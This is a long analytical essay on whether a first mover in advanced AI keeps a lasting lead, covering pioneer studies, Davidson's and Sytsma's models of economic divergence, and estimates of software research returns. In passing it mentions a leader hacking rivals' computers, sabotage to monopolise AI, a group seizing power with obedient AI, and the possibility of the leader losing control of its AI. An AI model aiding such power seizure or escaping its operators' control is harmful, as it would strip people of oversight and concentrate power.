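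In durable goods, 67 per cent of pioneers failed, compared with 28 per cent in nondurable goods. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods. If they are right, this is evidence against the idea that rapid progress naturally protects whoever is ahead. In a later article for MarketingProfs, they reported similar results from 66 markets, where most pioneers failed and few remained leaders for long.

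These figures somewhat overstate the case against pioneers. The comparison with early leaders is partly circular, because a firm counts as an early leader only if it has already beaten its competitors. The study also counts a pioneer as a failure once sales end under its original brand name, even if it made good money before then. It does not separate the effect of being early from the effects of price, advertising and management.

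The results also depend on how broadly one defines a product category. Golder and Tellis treat 3M's Thermofax as the pioneer in copying machines and Xerox, which entered nine years later, as a follower. Under a narrower definition, Xerox might be the pioneer of its own kind of copier. Golder and Tellis defend broad categories by arguing that, with narrow enough ones, any successful firm could count as a pioneer, so no evidence could disprove the theory that pioneers win. The same problem arises with AI. One company might be first to sell a chatbot and another first to automate research, and only the second milestone bears much on whether a self-improving AI brings a lasting lead.

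A company with a better product also has to compete under laws that somebody else enforces, so Xerox could not disable 3M's factories. A leader in AI that could attack its rivals' computers, or had a government willing to do so, might not need to outsell them.

### The isolated laboratory

A leader might try to avoid helping its rivals by keeping its AI in its own data centres until the AI is far superior to everyone else's. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that this would not work, even for a laboratory that had fully automated AI research. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep improving at its own tests without getting much better at anything outside the laboratory. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

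Reed starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it can practise. Programming is easy to practise because the work is text, and the internet holds vast amounts of code. For most other work, the internet holds descriptions and advice but few records of anyone doing it. He compares training on this material to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. He doubts that any AI company has data showing, for instance, which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

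Reed argues that even a better AI that could learn from fewer examples would be no further ahead when there are no relevant examples. He does not think the laboratory could simulate what it lacks either, because it would need some contact with the real task to tell whether the AI was learning the right lessons from the simulation. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test that uses problems from real software projects. Some information also does not exist until people act, such as how millions of customers will respond to a new product when most of them have not yet decided.

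The strongest objection is that people cope with unfamiliar work by learning as they go, and a sufficiently advanced AI might do the same soon after leaving the data centre. Reed doubts that a laboratory could develop this ability without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This claim is much less certain than his point about missing data, because he infers it largely from the uneven abilities of current AI, and automated researchers might find training methods that produce more general skills. Thousands of copies could also pool what they learned, and so learn a lot from a small amount of contact with the world.

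Reed discusses how soon superintelligence will arrive, not whether rivals will catch up. But if he is right, a leader has to put its AI to work in hospitals, factories and armies before it can get very far ahead. Deployment takes time, during which followers can improve. It also reveals what the leader's AI can do, gives competitors a product to study, and makes customers more productive.

A company can sell access to its AI without handing over the AI itself, however. Customers send in their problems and get back answers, while the leader learns which answers worked. If practice matters as much as Reed thinks, the company with the most customers may improve fastest, so selling would lengthen its lead. Much depends on who owns the data. Reed thinks that organisations with records of real economic activity have more power than they realise, and a hospital could give its records to two competing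 AI companies or to neither. A government with the leading AI could use it throughout its own army and industries without selling anything to a hostile state.

### If AI does all its own research

Earlier technologies did not do their own research, so IBM could overtake Remington Rand by hiring good engineers. If AI does all the research, a follower cannot catch up by hiring, because the best researchers are programs that the leader owns. This is the strongest reply to arguments from the history of technology. Alexander's examples and Golder and Tellis's failure rates are therefore weak evidence about what happens after full automation, but they remain relevant to the years before it, when leaders still depend on human researchers.

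The follower would keep some of its advantages. When a leader shows that something is possible, others can stop wasting effort on alternatives, whether their researchers are people or programs. A follower with AI nearly as good as the leader's might then work out the details quickly. But it would learn less from publications and former employees, since there would be few of either.

Hanson's point about the division of labour would largely fail, since one project could run as many specialists as its chips allowed. Suppose the leader has 5 per cent of the world's AI chips and everyone else has the other 95 per cent. If all the chips are used for research, the leader's AI has to be 19 times as efficient to match the combined output of the rest. With efficiency doubling every four months, that takes a lead of about 17 months. If the others do not share their work, and the largest of them has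 15 per cent of the chips, the leader's AI has to be only three times as efficient to match that rival, which takes a lead of just over six months. So it would matter even more than it does now whether the rest of the world keeps trading innovations, as Hanson claims it will.

Part of Christiano's argument also still holds. An AI that can do most AI research should come before one that can do all of it, and several projects will probably have the weaker kind. The leader would then have capable rivals when it began the last stretch toward full automation. Whether they stayed close would depend on how much faster research became as AI took over the remaining work, and on how much of the leader's progress they could copy.

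Full automation weakens Reed's argument least, because Reed already assumes it. If AI needs practice in the world, a leader that wants to build better weapons or run a larger economy will need time to get that practice, however good its automated researchers are. But Reed accepts that programming is an exception, and a leader that could win by breaking into its rivals' computers might not need many other skills.

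## The case that a lead lasts only under certain conditions

In an essay for Forethought on outgrowing the world, Tom Davidson asks what it would take for one country to become dominant through economic growth alone. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, uses a mathematical model of two competing economies to work out when an early lead in AGI widens by itself and when it closes.

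### Why the leader needs half of world output

Davidson considers a country that attacks nobody. Once AI and robots can do all human work, the country can spend its output on building more of them, and these produce more output to spend the same way. Growth may then keep speeding up, though Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate it much.

When growth accelerates, a fixed lead in time becomes an ever larger lead in output. At today's growth rate of about 3 per cent a year, a country with an economy 50 per cent larger than another's is 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead would make its economy 128 times as large as the other's, giving it over 99 per cent of their combined output.

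Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output, not just the largest share, before it can leave everyone else behind, because countries that trade with each other grow more like one big economy. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If it stopped trading with the countries that produce the other 75 per cent while they kept trading among themselves, they would outgrow it, assuming they had similar AI. Davidson doubts that the United States could bargain for a larger share, because its share would shrink if the talks failed.

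The United States might get past half of world output by being first with AGI. Britain's share rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900, and Davidson supposes that AI could do something similar for the United States. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now 1 to 3. An eightfold rise in that ratio would make it 8 to 3, giving the United States a little over 70 per cent of the total. The same rise would take China's share from a fifth to two thirds.

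Britain is an odd precedent for a country growing from 25 per cent of world output to over 70. Over four centuries, Britain's share rose from 1 per cent to 8, which took seven percentage points from everybody else. Going from 25 per cent to over 70 would take more than 45. British history shows that a leader's relative size can change a great deal, but it gives little reason to expect any country to pass half.

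A group of allies would have less far to go. By Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce 50.5 per cent of world output. Losing even Australia would end that majority, although allies missing from his list, such as South Korea, could make up the difference.

### The cost of cutting off trade

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on companies all over the world, and if the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about building chip-making machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade would cut every country's output by two thirds. A leader that had produced more than half of world output would still do so after the break. If its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months, and if it doubled every week,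 in 11 days.

Davidson therefore thinks a leader might accept the loss, or threaten to stop trading to win terms that let it outgrow the others anyway. He finds it especially plausible that the leader would withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

His example works because both sides lose the same proportion of their output. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output out of a world total of 100. If the break cuts its output to a fifth while the others keep half of theirs, the leader has 12 units left and the others have 20. The leader then has less than 40 per cent of the total, and the others can outgrow it. The leader might instead lose a smaller share than the others, since it would have the best AI, but most of the world's factories and mines would be elsewhere.

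### Keeping technology at home

The objection that worries Davidson most is that technology spreads to rivals. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century because they could adopt technologies that others had already developed. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with the computing power the model used to answer. Rivals can also train their models on the output of one that is for sale, or buy a robot and take it apart.

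Companies in the leading country would have strong reasons to sell AI abroad. A United States with AGI would have plenty of AI labour, but most of the workers, machines and raw materials that the AI could make more productive are in other countries. Davidson pictures American AI teaching German workers to build better robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation there. If one American company had a monopoly on AI, it might take most of the profit, but if several competed, German firms might keep most of it.

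Each of these sales would enrich the seller while shrinking America's share of future world output, because foreigners would learn from what they bought. To outgrow the world, the government would have to ban deals that make its own country richer. Davidson can imagine a small group doing this after seizing power with the help of obedient AI, but he thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending the existing export controls on AI chips. China could lead a similar bloc if it were ahead.

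How much the leader has to block depends partly on whether foreign engineers have good AI to help them copy. If AI invents things a hundred times as fast as people do, and engineers without it still need a year to take a product apart and reproduce it, their copy will be behind by what used to be a century of progress. If they have AI nearly as good as the leader's, they might copy almost as fast as the leader invents. Keeping the best AI from foreigners would therefore protect the lead more than guarding individual inventions, but it would cost the leader the most revenue.

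Selling AI abroad is the obvious way for the leader to raise its share of world output above half, but it also spreads technology the leader needs to keep to itself. So the leader would have to sell long enough to become very large, then stop before its customers had learned too much.

Davidson also considers whether the members of a winning bloc, like the conspirators in Bostrom's example, would hold back for fear that some of them would later shut out the rest. He replies that people take such risks in coups, that a common ideology might keep a bloc united, and that AI might help its members make binding promises. He adds that if the leader is a single country, its government can stop any part from breaking away. He finds ideology and government power the most convincing answers, but government power doesn't help a bloc of separate states, which has no government above it.

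### Space and the single company

Even a country that had outgrown everyone else might not stay ahead. If technology has limits, the leader will eventually reach them and stop improving, and the others will catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could stay ahead even then by claiming resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country that produced 90 per cent of world output when it became possible to collect the rest might claim 90 per cent of that energy, and would keep its share after others had matched its technology.

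It is much less clear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of the solar system, because its rivals could see what was coming and demand their share. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything. If it could not, space resources could make a dominant position permanent but could not create one. Either way, the leader would have to reach those resources while it was still ahead and defend its claims long afterwards.

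Davidson also works out what a single company would need. It would first have to monopolise the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips, or by lobbying or sabotage. This would give it nearly all of the world's AI labour. It would then need more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion worth. No company could buy that much, so it would have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion worth and had nine months before a rival caught up, its stock would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion.

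Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI, so the $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later decided that the calculation should start at the end of the burst of software progress that follows AGI, when the company's AI would be much better at designing machines. This made him think success more plausible. A company would also find it easier than a country to refuse sales that help its rivals. But its government would have to let it acquire the industrial base of a great power, and Davidson still thinks the whole scenario unlikely.

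### Three gaps

In the RAND report, a decisive economic advantage means that feedback in the economy widens an early lead until the follower has no realistic policy that would restore the balance in time. Sytsma distinguishes this from the power to coerce, because the leader might become vastly richer without being able to make the follower obey.

The model compares a leader with a follower on three measures. The technology gap is the difference in how much each unit of labour, human or AI, can produce. The deployment gap is the difference in how much AI labour each has put to work across its economy. The hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centres and energy each has for running AI. All three are logarithms of ratios, so a gap of 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

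Call these gaps T, D and H, and the gap in income per head Y. Their changes per year are:

Change in T = φ + λ₁T + β × min(D, H)

Change in D = ξ + ρT + λ₂D − τ × max(D − H, 0)

Change in H = ψ + μY + λ₃H

The first term in each line is a head start that fades. Each λ is the rate at which a gap would grow or shrink if the other two had no effect on it. A positive λ means the gap grows, and a λ of −0.14 means it halves in about five years.

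The technology gap also grows because a country learns from using AI, but only from AI that it has the hardware to run. Better technology widens the deployment gap by making AI worth using in more places, though τ slows this down when hardware is short. Higher income widens the hardware gap by paying for chips and data centres. The income gap is the sum of the technology and deployment gaps if investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, but incomes take longer to diverge if investment responds slowly.

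Sytsma tried these values:

| Symbol | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | Whether the technology gap shrinks or feeds itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | How fast the deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | How fast the hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Extra deployment due to better technology | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Investment of extra income in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
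| τ | Slowdown due to scarce hardware | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The range for λ₂ draws on how quickly people took up smartphones, and the range for λ₃ on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. There is no evidence for β or ρ, so Sytsma let them vary from no effect to a dominant one.

### When the gaps close

After the head starts fade, the feedback decides what happens. If hardware is plentiful, the technology and deployment gaps close when two conditions hold:

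λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ

The first condition is that the two gaps, on balance, tend to shrink by themselves. The second is that this tendency is stronger than the loop in which more deployment improves technology and better technology increases deployment.

Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.1. A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, which can sustain a technology gap of only 0.25, so the lead shrinks. If β and ρ are 0.3 instead, a technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of 1.5, which can sustain a technology gap of 2.25, so the lead grows. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. It could give the leader a decisive economic advantage even if AI never sped up AI research.

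But the ranges for β and ρ make this outcome very easy to produce. When λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative, their product is at most 0.108. If β and ρ each take random values between 0 and 1, βρ exceeds 0.108 about two thirds of the time. So with plentiful hardware, most combinations of β and ρ diverge even if technology leads fade as fast as the model allows.

Scarce hardware makes divergence harder. The leader can't learn from AI that it has no chips to run, so the lead widens only if extra income pays for enough new hardware. With quick investment and technology that doesn't feed itself, this happens when:

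βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

If technology and hardware leads both fade at 15 per cent a year (λ₁ and λ₃ are −0.15) and μ is 0.05, the lead widens when β is above 0.3. If μ is 0.01, β would have to exceed 2.1, far outside the range that Sytsma tried. The lowest value of μ, 0.003, roughly matches the share of world output spent on cloud computing in late 2025, and the highest, 0.1, matches a wartime mobilisation of 10 per cent of GDP. For this loop to widen the lead at these rates of fading, μ must be about 0.02 or more, which means mobilising roughly 2 per cent of GDP.

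If λ₁ is positive, neither condition can keep the follower from falling further behind. The product λ₁λ₂ is then negative, while βρ can't be, so the gaps diverge. The same is true when hardware is scarce, throughout the ranges in the model. The sign of λ₁ therefore matters more than anything else in the simulations.

### How strongly technology feeds itself

No past technology offers a value for a positive λ₁. Sytsma derives the top of the range from estimates by Daniel Eth and Davidson of how much automation could speed up AI research:

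1. AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months, which is a growth rate of ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.4 a year.
2. Automated research makes this progress four times as fast. A leader who alone has automated research gains an extra (4 − 1) × 1.4 a year.
3. Half of the software progress counts towards the quality of a country's technology in general.
4. A quarter of the leader's extra progress remains as a lasting gap after the follower has copied what it can.

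The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

The half in the third step has some support from studies of how much algorithms contribute to AI progress. The quarter in the fourth step is a single assumed number for diffusion, which Davidson was most unsure about, and the result depends heavily on it. It would be 0.21 if only a tenth of the extra progress survived copying, and 1.05 if half did.

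The model also seems to use the result incorrectly. The calculation gives the difference between the two countries' growth rates, which would add 0.53 to the technology gap each year. But the model multiplies λ₁ by the existing gap, so the gap grows like compound interest. The two methods agree only when the gap is 1, which means the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good.

At the top of the range, the lead would become enormous with or without the mistake, because adding 0.53 a year would still produce a hundredfold technology gap in under nine years. The mistake matters more lower in the range. Starting with a gap of 0.5, adding 0.1 a year for 20 years would make the leader's technology 12 times as good as the follower's, whereas compounding at 10 per cent a year would make it 40 times as good.

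### The 4,000 simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, choosing each parameter at random and giving every value in its range the same chance. Each run covered 20 years. The runs fell equally into eight scenarios, which differed in how long the leader's head start lasted and how quickly investment responded:

| Head start | Gaps close, fast investment | Gaps close, slow investment | Hundredfold income gap, fast investment | Hundredfold income gap, slow investment |
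|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start barely changed how often the gaps closed, but it made a hundredfold income gap more likely within the 20 years. Starting from equal incomes, the leader's economy has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to open a gap that large. In the remaining runs, the feedback favoured the leader but worked slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's, a smaller gap than many between countries today.

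Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive λ₁. These runs took about ten years on average to reach the gap. The hardware loop accounted for another 80, which took longer, and the development flywheel for two. Leads that began with the flywheel usually ran into a hardware shortage as deployment grew. The RAND report emphasises that an economy can diverge drastically without self-improving AI. This does happen in the model, but rarely within 20 years.

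These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about five runs in eight. In those runs, technology sped up its own growth, and divergence was inevitable. If the range had been −0.30 to 0.10, the proportion would have been one in four.

In the model's results, the chance of a hundredfold gap depends heavily on whether technology is self-reinforcing. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λ₁, meaning self-reinforcing technology, and 78 per cent of that number reached a hundredfold gap. About 1,500 should have had a negative λ₁. Of these, about 56 per cent closed their gaps and 5 per cent reached a hundredfold gap. Someone who accepted the rest of the model would therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 13 per cent of the time if they gave self-reinforcing technology a 10 per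 cent chance, and about 70 per cent of the time if they gave it a 90 per cent chance.

### What the follower can do

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could recover after the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. The stronger of the two policies, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, disrupts its supply chains and makes it harder to turn income into new hardware. In the model, this weakens learning from deployment and investment in hardware, and lowers λ₁.

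In runs with self-reinforcing technology, even the strong version of this policy averted a hundredfold gap only 11.5 per cent of the time. When it failed, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years. In runs without self-reinforcing technology, it averted the gap 92.8 per cent of the time. A milder policy of trying to limit where the leader can deploy its AI averted 0.8 per cent of hundredfold gaps in runs with self-reinforcing technology and 19.3 per cent in runs without it.

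Strong denial probably has a low success rate against self-reinforcing technology largely because it lowers λ₁ by only 0.06. If λ₁ is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 0.5, that reduction makes it negative only 12 per cent of the time. The follower might do much better if it could disrupt the leader's research directly, and might do worse if chip restrictions hardly affected research. The simulations can't show which is more realistic, because Sytsma chose the size of the reduction.

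Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. Strong early denial averts about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps from self-reinforcing technology. But force also matters a great deal. Against the slower loops, strong denial at a fivefold gap succeeded 92.8 per cent of the time, and weak denial only 30.1 per cent.

It is also hard to see how a country with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such a policy. Today the leader, the United States, uses controls on AI chips against its rivals. A follower could deny the leader advanced chips only if it or its allies controlled something the leader couldn't do without.

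Denial's success against the slower loops also shows that the term "decisive economic advantage" is ambiguous. The verbal definition requires that the follower have no realistic way to restore the balance, but in the simulations Sytsma counts every run in which feedback favours the leader, including runs that the follower could have turned around. The hundredfold gap only measures how severe the divergence becomes. The model is therefore much better at identifying leads that grow if nobody intervenes than leads that the follower could not reverse.

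### What the model leaves out

The model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. Sytsma drops this assumption in an appendix. If AI and people then contribute equally to a country's labour, a 10 per cent increase in AI deployment raises total labour by only about 5 per cent. This weakens the loops that run through deployment, especially in the early years, when people still do much of the work. It doesn't necessarily prevent a decisive economic advantage, because the effect disappears as AI takes over the work.

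The model also keeps the λs constant for 20 years, however wide the gaps become. But a follower that is far behind has more to copy, so it may catch up faster. Sytsma notes that including this effect could turn an endlessly widening gap into a very large but finite one. A positive λ₁ would also have to fall eventually if discoveries in AI became harder to make. With a constant positive λ₁, the logarithm of the technology gap grows exponentially, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold, then 256-fold at equal intervals, which no economy could sustain for long.

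Sytsma also assumes that AI systems do what their operators want. If the leader lost control of its AI, the income gap would be a poor guide to who had won.

The model leaves out third countries that could form an alliance with either side, which is perhaps its most important omission for a contest between states. Its two economies also do not explicitly trade goods or services with each other. It represents cases like Davidson's German factories, which use American AI and learn from it, only through a general tendency for gaps to shrink. The model also measures income per head, so a hundredfold gap means a hundredfold difference in total output only if the two populations are equal. A country of 10 million people with a hundred times the income per head of a country of 1.4 billion would still have the smaller economy. By Davidson's reasoning, such a country could not yet outgrow the world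 unless it kept the others from trading with each other or from copying its technology.

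## Does AI speed up its own development enough?

In Sytsma's simulations, a lead rarely became enormous unless technology sped up its own growth. Nobody knows whether AI will speed up its own progress once it takes over AI research. People who expect a first mover to pull far ahead of everyone else think it will, while many of their critics think discoveries will become harder to make faster than AI gets better at making them. Economists and forecasters have tried to reduce the disagreement to a single number, r, which stands for the returns to software research.

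### How r works

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define r as the number of times AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software has doubled when AI can do twice as much thinking on the same chips, whether because it needs less computation or because it is more capable. If r is 2, doubling all the research done so far would double the software twice, making it four times as good.

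Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the chips run more AI researchers, but the next improvement is harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with hardware that can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two.

In the first example, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before: 2, then 6, then 18. The number of researchers only doubles each time, so the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress continues but slows. In the second example, the number of papers needed rises by only half each time: 2, then 3, then 4.5. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1.1 months, and keep getting shorter. In theory, the software becomes infinitely good eight months after the start.

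If each doubling took exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling would take the same time. That is the case where r is 1. The first example has an r of about 0.63 and the second an r of about 1.7. In general, each doubling takes this many times as long as the one before:

2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before when r is 0.7, and 0.63 times as long when r is 3. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days when r is 0.7, for a total improvement of about 30-fold in a bit under a year. When r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and under the formula improvement becomes infinite in less than three months.

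Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as AI approaches the limit of what a given set of chips can do, and r would be 0 at that limit. They doubt that the limit is just above human level, because humans are only the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science.

### Estimates from past research

No AI has yet done all its own research, so estimates of r come from research by people. The basic method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson's roughest estimate covers computer algorithms of all kinds. They divide a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, which gives an r of 4. They advise treating this estimate with great caution.

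Better evidence comes from AI itself, much of it from the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch, used the number of published papers in a field as a stand-in for research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets their results beside those of Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and of Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating idea production*:

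| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Eth and Davidson think such figures leave out two kinds of progress. Developers also improve a model after its main training run, by giving it tools or training it further, and these gains multiply the others. Models also gain new capabilities, which measures of efficiency mostly leave out. Including each of these might double r, so Eth and Davidson estimated it at about 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments and researchers in their scenario would not.

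A range for r that extends both below and above 1 allows very different rates of software improvement. If the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 430-fold in the first year when r is 0.9, about 4,000-fold when r is 1, and about 2 million-fold when r is 1.1. Almost none of the estimates are precise enough to distinguish between these values.

The data behind these estimates are also poor. Ho and Whitfill point out that a count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" commonly used in language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. They also tried measuring the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025 instead of counting papers. Those figures imply an r of just under 1, but they leave out the academic research that OpenAI drew on. If that research grew more slowly than OpenAI, as Ho and Whitfill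 think likely, the true r is higher.

However, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most software progress might come from better data, and much of the measured gain might come from a handful of changes that help more as models get larger. An AI company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep getting gains from those changes for long. Automated researchers could still improve the data, though Reed argues that some of the best data may have to come from outside the laboratory.

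### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The usual assumption that a single number can describe software also implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore splits r in two. Efficiency returns measure how quickly AI comes to need less computing power for tasks it can already do, and capability returns measure how quickly it takes over tasks that only people could do before. Both have to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating with the same chips and human staff. If AI only becomes more efficient, the people who do the remaining tasks limit progress. If it takes over new tasks but still needs as much computing power for each one, the same chips have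 to cover more and more work.

For efficiency, Tadepalli pooled four estimates. The most relevant one tracks the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The pooled estimate is that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, a logarithmic growth rate of 0.92. Research staff grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.86 a year. Dividing the efficiency rate by the staff rate gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52.

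Tadepalli measures capability using the "time horizon" from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. After removing the part of the trend that comes from more computing power, he estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

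The capability figure may well be too high, because it relies on 96 tasks from METR's test suite being a fair sample of what AI researchers spend their time on. METR took the task lengths from timed attempts by professionals, so the suite probably has too few months-long projects. Tadepalli gives a range to allow for this, and at its low end each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30 per cent of the remaining work.

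He then drew random values for the uncertain inputs 200,000 times. Progress accelerated without end in 49 per cent of the draws, but he warns that this is not the probability that it will happen. The ranges he drew from reflect the published evidence, which is noisy and describes past AI. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of draws. Progress kept accelerating in 85 per cent of the draws where efficiency progress was in its fastest fifth, and in none where it was in its slowest fifth.

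Even if Tadepalli's central estimate of r, 1.07, is right, the acceleration would be gentle at first. By Eth and Davidson's formula, each doubling would be only about 4 per cent quicker than the last, so a doubling time of one month would take about a year to fall to two weeks.

Tadepalli's model never reaches full automation, because people always keep some share of the tasks. It also gives no special role to AI with better judgement than any human researcher, though other forecasters expect such judgement to matter a great deal. And it counts the chips that run the AI researchers, but not the chips they need for experiments.

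### Experiments need chips

If AI labour became abundant while the supply of chips stayed fixed, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examine how much the outcome depends on whether labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, more labour can make up for fewer experiments, for instance because researchers choose and design them better.

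When the elasticity is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort, however many researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if improvements got easier to find as the software got better. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the period, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in the cost of researchers relative to computing went with about 2.6 per cent more computing per researcher. Computing and researchers therefore seem to replace each other quite easily.

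But researchers may need to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those experiments have become more expensive as models have grown. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

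The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions. The second estimate uses a more realistic description of research, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That implies every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, and they acknowledge the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

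Ho and Whitfill tried a case in between, with an elasticity of exactly 1. A fixed supply of chips then puts no absolute ceiling on research, but adding only labour brings smaller gains. They estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of AI companies' research spending, so r falls to a third of its value when the supply of chips stays fixed. This lowers their estimate of r for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and brings all the others below 1 as well.

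Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways round a shortage of chips:

- Efficient algorithms make each experiment cheaper.
- Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.
- Careful researchers can catch bugs beforehand and stop an experiment once it has told them enough.
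- Work on prompts, tools and fine-tuning needs less computing power in the first place.

The first of these helps less than it seems to. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms also increase what a company can get out of its largest training run. If a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the compute an experiment needs by a factor of ten but also makes the best model ten times larger in effect, the company can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. The second is much more promising, provided that small experiments remain a good guide as models grow.

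Software progress could be very fast even with a shortage of chips. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a formula in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is about 0.83. Unlimited AI labour would then make software progress about 30 times as fast as today, fitting a year's progress into 12 days. This ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. If labour and computing start with equal weight in the formula, the maximum speedup is 32-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 but only twofold at 0.5.

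Training takes time as well as chips. The main training run for a leading model can last several months, and automated researchers would have to wait for it too. Eth and Davidson argue that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten its runs. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make training three times as fast and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. That delay could matter a lot in a race, because a follower a few months behind might catch up with the leader's last model while the leader was still training its next one.

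### What AI contributed in 2026

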